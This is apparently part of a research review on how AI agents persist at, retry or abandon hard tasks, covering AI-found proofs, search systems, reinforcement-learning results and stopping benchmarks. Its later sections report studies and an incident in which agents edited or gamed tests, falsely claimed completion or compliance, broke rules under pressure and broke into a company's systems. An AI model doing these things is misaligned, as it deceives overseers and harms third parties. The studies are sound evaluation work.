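The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has a better documented history. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the proof shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth, in a finite time. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether this could happen. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were announced in 2000 with a prize of a million dollars each.

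Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the search. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It set agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few other important ones. The agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them had started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

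TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. The same model produced the October results in an average of three hours each.

Effort on this scale could succeed without much learning. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.007% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. But the agents may also have ruled out approaches and built on one another's partial results. The hours and the number of agents don't show how many approaches failed or how much those failures helped.

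The agents also started with more than the problem statement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models, before a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on his sessions with the company's coding tool. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but received no answer about training.

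Whatever the facts of that dispute, OpenAI says the rumours inspired its effort. News that somebody has solved a problem is useful even without details, because it removes one of the best reasons to give up. An agent working on an unsolved problem usually has no such encouragement.

### The hundred most discussed problems

Progress extends well beyond a single company's release. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

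Brute-force search seems unlikely to explain this, because most of the results were not counterexamples. Search can be a good way to find counterexamples. For instance, a single graph can disprove a conjecture about all graphs, and a machine can test a great many. djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release (78 out of 372).

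Most of the results therefore needed a general argument. A system can also search for these by trial and error, writing many proofs and letting Lean reject the bad ones, but there are so many possible arguments that it needs good judgement about which to try. The results are strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence about what a system does after a failure, because a model with better first ideas also solves more problems.

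The length of the final proof doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it either. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A counterexample that takes five pages to explain may have taken minutes to find or may have followed thousands of failed constructions.

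The pace may also slow because the 32 solved problems were probably easier for AI, on average, than the remaining 68.

### Persistence from an outer program

Some systems make discoveries without asking a language model to persist at all. An outer program keeps the work going and calls the model whenever it needs a new idea. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an influential version in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any solution. The system then repeats four steps:

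- It picks an earlier program from a database, with a preference for high scores.
- It shows this program to a language model, along with other past attempts and their scores, and asks for a change.
- It runs the changed program and scores the result.
- It adds promising results to the database.

The model cannot quit because it does not control when the search ends. If it proposes a bad change, the program keeps the earlier version and calls the model again. The database serves as memory and holds far more attempts than would fit in one context window.

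An outer program that keeps every improvement can make success far more likely, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. Suppose a solution requires ten improvements, and each proposal has a 1% chance of supplying the next one. With the program, the system needs about 1,000 proposals on average. A system that starts afresh each time must get all ten right at once, and each attempt has a one in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding.

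The calculation assumes that the score rises with each improvement, as it does in many optimisation problems. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. An attempted proof often has no such score, because a proof with one missing step may be nearly finished or worthless.

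Novikov and colleagues also tested whether keeping intermediate results helps. The system did clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, which amounts to independent restarts. It also did worse without the extra context in the prompt, so the model does seem to make some use of information about earlier attempts. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, the full system matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

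AlphaEvolve leaves the model unchanged. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains the model during the search, using only its own scored attempts at the problem. Lessons from those attempts are then stored in the model as well as in a database. Using the open model GPT-OSS 120B and a few hundred dollars per problem, the researchers reported every problem they attempted and set new records on almost all of them, including an Erdős problem and the design of fast code for graphics processors.

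These systems show that a search can persist even if the model inside it does not. Whether the outer program's persistence counts as the system's own ability is a separate question. People still have to choose the problem and write the scoring program, which is often the hardest part when the goal is vague.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Most research consists of smaller jobs than proving a theorem, and many of them are not scored automatically. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers such work. Of the research tasks given to OpenAI's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

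Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR's tests suggest that agents do worst where they get no quick feedback, as on its tasks that require judgement. A lack of quick feedback does not easily explain the result for serving code, which engineers can test and time much like the programs in AutoLab. Agents may struggle because the code has to fit into a large existing system, where a change can pass its own tests and still cause problems elsewhere.

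In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on slightly more than half of their research tasks, which were much shorter. One likely reason is that METR's instructions include everything the agent needs to know, whereas a researcher's request often relies on knowledge of the project.

The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to attribute to any one ability. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and by October they had seven more months of experience with what agents do well. They may also have chosen more ambitious tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement. The figures also count only "unaided" successes. An agent that goes wrong and finishes after a short hint from a researcher does not count as a success, although the hint may have only pointed out the error, which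 the agent then fixed. To measure recovery, OpenAI would have to report how often agents went wrong, how often they noticed, and how much help they needed when they didn't.

### Counting the failures

A single proof of a famous open problem is enough to refute the claim that AI systems cannot sustain a long, original argument, no matter how many other attempts failed. The October release is stronger evidence, because 372 results in many areas of mathematics cannot all be luck, and their modest average cost makes it unlikely that each required a vast search.

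Claims about persistence require data on failed runs. Two models could each solve 9% of a set of problems, even if one abandoned most of the problems within minutes and the other worked through every idea it had. More time would help the first model much more than the second. An outsider needs to know how many runs each problem received, how much computing each run used and why it ended to tell the two models apart.

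Current proposals for openness would provide only part of this. Constantin reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A company could comply fully and still publish nothing about the 3,628 problems on which its model made no progress.

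Choosing the problems in advance solves part of the difficulty. In February 2026, mathematicians posed ten research questions, called First Proof, which they had already answered without publishing the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten and sharing its proof attempts, so readers could examine the failures as well as the successes. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but all ten had known solutions, so a failed attempt could not be blamed on an impossible problem.

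## Training when every attempt fails

During training, a model that fails every attempt at a problem usually learns nothing from it. Failure can therefore matter more in training than in use, where the model can always try again. This is the specific worry behind the claim that training is brittle on hard problems, and it follows from the arithmetic of a common training method.

### Learning from a group of attempts

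Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a checker scores each one, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the change depends on each answer's *advantage*,

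Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's mean score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

If one of 16 answers is right, the mean score is 0.06 and σ is 0.24. The right answer has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26, so a rare success strongly affects the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Some of the wrong answers may have been close to right, but they all get the same score.

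A model that solves a problem with probability p has at least one success in a group of 16 attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is 81% for p = 10%, 15% for p = 1% and 1.6% for p = 0.1%. Problems with such low success rates are common in practice. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attempted each problem in a popular training set 32 times and found a right answer to fewer than half of them.

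The missing signal slows learning but doesn't always prevent it. If a problem with p = 0.1% comes up 100 times in training, the model makes 1,600 attempts and has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.16%. Qu and colleagues collected problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems still raised its single-attempt success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%, presumably because the model learned from a few lucky successes.

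### Getting a first success

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts, but as with independent restarts, the number needed is proportional to 1/p. Some methods therefore move attempts from easy problems to hard ones, as *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes.

Partial credit can give failed attempts different scores. If the score is the share of tests a program passes, a program that passes three out of ten tests scores higher than one that passes none, and the model can learn from the difference. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) recommends starting with partial credit on hard programming problems. Even then, the model may need hundreds or thousands of training steps per problem before its learning suddenly speeds up, so a developer who stops early could wrongly conclude that the model can't learn to solve the problem. Partial credit, like AlphaEvolve's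 search, needs a score that rises as attempts get closer to a solution.

Developers can also add easier problems, hoping the model will learn skills it can use on the harder ones. Qu and colleagues tested this and their own method, which gives the model the opening of a human solution. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. Half of the training examples included the opening and half did not, because the model would eventually have to solve problems without it. The table gives success rates after training. AIME is a demanding American school mathematics competition.

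| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, within 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, with openings, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

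Adding easy problems improved the AIME score but hurt performance on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of training to keep improving a model where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. In an experiment with two problems, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem slowed it down a lot. Each hard problem also makes up a smaller share of the larger set, which may contribute to the drop in performance. The experiment mixed easy and hard problems from the start, so it does not show what happens when the easy ones come first.

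The openings helped most when there were many easy problems. The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so some of the improvement could come from memorised answers. But the openings also raised the single-attempt score on another competition, HMMT 2025, to 37.8%, from 31.0% with training on the hard problems alone. When the model was trained to copy the full human solutions, it solved only 2.0% of the hard problems in a single attempt, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%.

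Self-correction seems to be part of the reason the openings work. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model not to restate or revisit anything in the opening. It then solved more problems when given the opening but fewer without it. When a model goes back over the early steps, it practises working from points it could have reached on its own, which may be why the benefit lasts after the opening is removed.

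Human solutions exist for most training problems, but the skills a model learns from them would have to carry over to unsolved problems, which have none. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reduces the dependence on human help by having the model write its own hints.

### Runs that explode or lose variety

Training can also go wrong on problems where the model does succeed. Researchers watch for this partly by tracking entropy, which here measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The model writes almost at random if entropy rises too far, but if it falls too far, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and stops finding better ones. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes this second failure, called *entropy collapse*, as early overconfidence that reduces a model's ability to explore.

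Trying to prevent the second failure can cause the first. Qu and colleagues added a reward for higher entropy to encourage the model to explore. Entropy grew out of control early in training and never recovered, while the model could solve about the same share of hard problems as with ordinary training. Loosening the limit on how far one update can change the model also raised entropy without making many more problems solvable. The researchers explain that a large update towards one rare success weakens the model's usual choices before it has properly learned the new ones. The model becomes less certain, its attempts become more random, and the next update makes both problems worse.

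They also tried rewarding the model for succeeding at least once in k attempts. This lowered performance on the hard problems, and larger values of k lowered it more. A group of attempts with no success still gets no reward under this rule, so the rule doesn't provide the missing training signal.

Loss of variety is harder to notice because the usual score, success on one attempt, keeps rising. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with groups of eight answers. The model's success rate on one attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Training had made the model much more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve at all.

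In Zhou's explanation, the model gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model more certain in general, so the rare correct approach may disappear before training reinforces it.

In the proposed fix, a frozen copy of the original model attempts each problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, training on that problem proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training on it only penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Success on one attempt rose to 29.0%, and success within 256 attempts to 73.0%. In a single comparison run, applying a penalty of this kind to every problem achieved only 23.8% and 70.3%. Ordinary training reached 25.0% on one attempt whether it stopped after 300 steps or 1,000. Stopping at 300 kept slightly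 more variety (70.2% within 256 attempts), so the last 700 steps seem to have improved neither measure.

The overall scores are better evidence that the fix works than that the explanation is correct. Zhou also reports that ordinary training lost 654 borderline problems that the original model could solve, yet gives the total lost across all problems as 201. The two counts cannot both be right for the same set of problems.

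### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

The same pattern had already started a dispute over what reinforcement learning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

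*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main replies. One was that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve. The other was that the results look better for training when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. A model with more varied answers benefits more from such luck, and the original models' answers are usually more varied than the trained models'.

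Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the specific changes that make a trained model better. On 120 AIME problems, training raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt score from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the trained and original models scored about the same, at 61.4% and 61.6%. Training also made the model's answers more uniform. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2.

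The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but whenever the trained model's first choice for the next word fragment differed, they used the trained model's choice instead. This changed only about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35%.

Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed points in the layout of an answer, whether or not anything was wrong, which cut the original model's score from 10.0% to 4.5%. In Tsui's experiments, the same word greatly improved self-correction, but it always followed an error. Training may therefore teach a model when to doubt its work, which is harder to copy than the habit of writing "Wait".

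With 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model. The combined model's lead over the original model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices are evidently useful in ways its own score over many attempts does not reflect, but the experiment does not prove that training created any new solutions.

Cai and colleagues present the strongest evidence that training can help a model solve problems it could not solve before, but their method adds outside knowledge. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and the original model trained on the solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated this cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three sets of test problems, success within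 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, the newly trained model solved 226. The original model would have solved some of these with another 256 attempts. The net change is a fairer measure because luck affects both the gains and the losses. The number of unsolved cases fell by 188, from 538 to 350.

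Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could produce such scores, and Qu and colleagues warn that short limits make easy problems look hard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models finishing their answers within the limit.

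The dispute matters less for long tasks than it might seem. If a task has ten necessary steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the task about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the whole task is in practice a new ability. The 2026 experiments also used models with at most eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how far the much larger training programmes at leading companies extend a model's abilities.

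### Training a model to retry

Most of these remedies change the problem, the score or the number of attempts. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* describes a method that changes what happens after a failure. Its two small vision models answer questions about tiny details in large, cluttered images, and can zoom in before answering. Most of their failures came from giving up or answering too early. During ordinary training, every attempt failed in 38.0% of groups of attempts for Qwen3-VL-8B and 44.1% for Gemma4-E4B.

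When a model gives a wrong answer during training, the new method deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps the record of earlier zooms. It then starts the model's next turn with a fixed statement that the evidence is not yet decisive and that the model should inspect a different region, and forces it to zoom again. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches its limit. Between 18% and 29% of failed first attempts ended in success this way, and the share of groups with no success fell to 23.0% and 25.5%.

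The researchers used *masking*, which leaves text in the context but excludes it from the update, to control which parts of these runs the model learned from. Each deleted wrong answer became a separate training example, with the earlier zooms masked. Training could then discourage the premature answer without discouraging the preceding search, which might have been sensible. They also masked the fixed text, since the model had not generated it. Without that mask, training became unstable and accuracy across all difficulty levels fell from 70.3% to 63.7%.

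During training, the answer key determines when the model retries. The model has no key after training, so it also learned to judge whether to accept its answer or keep looking. The table gives accuracy on the hardest images.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 27.4% |
| The same, with extra fresh attempts after failure | 59.4% | – |
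| Retries that keep the search history | 66.0% | 40.6% |

Fresh attempts alone account for 9.4 of the 16 points that Qwen gained over ordinary training. The other 6.6 points are the better estimate of what the model gained from continuing failed searches and learning when to retry. Across all difficulty levels, the advantage over fresh attempts was only 2.3 points. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to use all its turns only raised its score on the hardest images from 50.0% to 52.8%. Forced continuation had also helped little in PlanBench-XL.

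The training made Qwen more persistent in both useful and useless ways. An AI judge found premature stopping in 9.7% of its runs, down from 29.2% before any training. The share of runs in which it noticed an error rose from 6.2% to 64.9%, and the share in which it successfully changed its approach rose from 2.5% to 49.1%. But the share in which it repeated a failed action also rose, from 3.7% to 45.2%. The judge recorded only whether each behaviour occurred at least once in a run, and longer runs give every behaviour more chances to occur. Even so, the model learned to keep going more thoroughly than it learned to avoid repeating itself. SCoRe, which rewards a better second answer, does not address this repetition either, because it stops after one revision.

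### How much of a long run to imitate

Developers can also teach persistence by example. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 runs in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked at a computer terminal. They trained four versions, each on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of every run. Later parts of a run are more likely to show the stronger model dealing with its own failures. Each version attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

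| Tokens imitated per run | Successful attempts | Successful attempts that included an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the shortest examples produce too little persistence and the longest too much, with the best balance at 12,000 tokens. The claim about the shortest examples is plausible. The 4,000-token version sometimes detected an error in its output but dismissed it as acceptable. On a task where the first build of an old program always fails and the agent has to repair it, successes rose from two out of eight with the shortest examples to seven with the longest. But the number of error-free successes also rose, and the share of successes that included an error stayed between 74% and 78%. Longer examples may have made the agent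 better in general without making it especially good at recovery.

The evidence for too much persistence is weaker. Successful runs averaged 12.7 steps with the longest examples, modestly more than the 10.8 with the 12,000-token ones. On a task involving the text editor Vim, successes fell from five out of eight with 8,000 tokens to three with 16,000, while the average run grew from 13 steps to 23. By the researchers' own standard, a difference of two successes is within sampling noise. The 4,000-token version, which supposedly gives up too soon, averaged even more steps on this task, 28, and solved it four times.

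The order of training may matter more than the length of the examples. When Dang and colleagues trained first on 8,000 tokens and then on the longer runs up to 16,000, successful attempts rose from 110 to 123, although this also involved extra training. Keeping only the 75% of long runs that were most predictable to the model gave 126 successes, which is too close to 123 to show that the selection helped.

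The failed runs show excess persistence more clearly. In a task of collecting data from a web page, the version with the longest examples often had a working program, then tried to fix a minor formatting flaw. It either kept correcting the flaw or introduced a new error that broke the program.

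## Tasks that cannot or should not be finished

A measure of persistence has to score decisions to stop as well as decisions to continue, because stopping is sometimes right. An agent should stop when a task is impossible, when the only way to finish it breaks a rule, or when another try is unlikely to be worth the resources it would use. An agent that breaks a working program while polishing its formatting would also have done better to stop.

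### When to give up

Suppose a task is solvable with probability one half. If it is solvable, each try succeeds with probability 0.2, and if it isn't, every try fails. Success adds 100 to the score and each try subtracts 2.

Each failure is evidence that the task is unsolvable, because failure is certain on an unsolvable task and only 80% likely on a solvable one. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.8. The odds start at 1, so after n failures they are 0.8^n, and the probability that the task is solvable is

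qₙ = 0.8^n / (1 + 0.8^n).

The next try is then worth 100 × 0.2 × qₙ.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Value of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9 |
| 9 | 11.8% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.9 |

The agent should stop after ten failures, when the expected value of another try first falls below its cost, because that value keeps falling with each further failure. In general, it should stop once qₙ, the probability after n failures that the task is solvable, falls below c/(pV), where c is the cost of a try, p is its chance of success on a solvable task and V is the value of success. In this example, the threshold is 2/(0.2 × 100), or 10%.

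An agent that stops after ten failures abandons 11% of the solvable tasks and completes 45% of all tasks. An agent that makes up to 50 tries completes almost exactly 50%, so a benchmark that counts completions ranks it higher. But the second agent spends 100 on every unsolvable task and loses an average of 5 per task, while the first gains an average of 30 per task.

Hard, valuable problems justify more tries. If p were 0.02 and success were worth 1,000, the threshold would still be 10%, but the agent would reach it only after 109 failures, because each failure on such a hard problem is weak evidence that the problem is impossible. The rule also assumes that tries don't improve, so an agent that learns from its failures may be right to continue for longer.

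In practice, nobody gives the agent these probabilities. Even benchmark designers can struggle to tell a difficult task from a broken one. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved. Only 78 had a working reference solution and no visible disqualifying fault. The other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

### ImpossibleBench

Sometimes an agent can discover directly that a task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and made the tests contradict the instructions. In "one-off" tasks, it changed one expected result. For example, a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. In "conflicting" tasks, it added a second test that contradicted an existing one. The agent could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.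 Its prompt said to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No honest solution can pass, so every pass involves a shortcut, such as editing a test or writing code to satisfy the faulty one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of short one-off programming puzzles. These rates are approximate because some of the altered test files were broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, therefore dropped 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones.

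Repeated submissions raised the average pass rate across the models from 80% to 83% on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human had a much larger effect. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Results on newer models

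In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. They ran each model 120 times.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut | Share of these in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
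| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The prompt was ambiguous because it told agents to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models took a shortcut in 280 runs. The high shortcut rates therefore reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions as much as any general readiness to cheat. The ambiguity doesn't excuse the models' silence afterwards, because their reasoning had recognised the conflict in 97% of the runs with a shortcut.

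Pressure from repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86% among DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. This comparison was exploratory. Ozer and Nti's preregistered test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Newer models are not always more honest about failure. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completion than from the company's earlier models. But *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, including mathematical research and office work, found cheating common among leading models.

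### Unfinished-Bench

In other cases, an agent could finish the task but a rule forbids it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 such situations in seven simulated organisations. In one, the agent is asked to pay out a research grant. The finance procedure requires two signatures, but the payment has only one, and the people who could sign are away until the run ends. The agent should do whatever part of the work is allowed, then stop and report what is missing.

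The researchers put the rule either in an internal document that the task points to or in the user's own request. They ran each version with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of general instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and up to six automatic messages telling it to keep going whenever it stopped. Each message stated that it did not come from the user, so that the agent would not mistake it for permission. A program checked the records for violations. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

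| Model | Rule in document, no pressure | Rule in document, pressure | Rule from user, no pressure | Rule from user, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8% | 82.0% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9% | 79.9% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 12.4% |
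| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2% | 13.9% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Pressure added 11 points to the average when the rule was in a document. Where the rule appeared mattered more, with a gap of 27 points even without pressure. The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that an AI judge reviewed, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it.

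An agent could have a low violation rate because it is timid or incapable, so the researchers also ran a version with no rule against the action. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of these runs, the highest rate of any model, so general timidity does not explain its restraint when the rule applied. gpt-oss-20b took the action in only 63.9% of runs. It often used no work tools, and some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the work.

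In another control, the harness gave the agent an extra turn but sent only the notice that the message was automatic, without telling it to continue. Violations differed significantly from the runs without pressure in only one of 24 combinations of model and rule position, so the instruction to continue seems to matter more than the extra turn. However, this control used half as many tasks and could have missed small effects.

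The re-prompts explain at most half of the added violations. In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only under pressure, and in half of these it did so before any re-prompt. Some pairs would have differed by chance. The published rates imply that in about 50 document pairs, the agent broke the rule only *without* pressure.

All 12 models were open and used the same harness, and the pressure came from prompts. Training can also make agents too persistent, as some terminal agents showed. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had been trained to persist. They rarely abandoned a task and turned increasingly to forbidden methods when they could not solve it.

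### What a single score rewards

An agent can fully complete an Unfinished-Bench task only by breaking the task's rule, so a benchmark that scored completion alone would favour the models with the most violations. A benchmark that relied on the agents' own reports would also miss many violations, because in 60 of the 178 that the judge reviewed, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied. PushBench avoids part of this problem by counting false completions separately.

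How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a published measurement. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, with the higher figure counting runs in which the model cheated as successes, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that leaving those runs out removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) studied 23 security-contest tasks and found that, in the baseline condition, every success on five of them came from cheating.

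Scoring only the decision to stop creates the opposite problem. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to revise the harness around GPT-5.5, keeping the versions that stopped correctly on impossible customer-service tasks. On new tasks, the selected harness stopped correctly no more often than before (8 times out of 32) and completed only 9 of 32 solvable tasks, down from 19. A search that rewarded both stopping correctly and completing solvable tasks produced a harness that completed 19 solvable tasks and stopped correctly on 10 impossible ones. Each figure comes from one run per task, so only the large fall in completed tasks is clear.

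A model trained to stop sensibly can also look weak if every task in a benchmark is solvable. Each decision to give up then counts as an error, even if it was reasonable on the evidence the agent had.

### Paired tasks

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing the same agent on two versions of a task that look alike, only one of which can be solved. For example, Chen and colleagues ask an agent to recover eleven lost records. In one version all eleven exist, and in the other only five ever did. The same behaviour then means different things in the two versions. An agent that stops after recovering five records has given up early in the first version but has found every record in the second.

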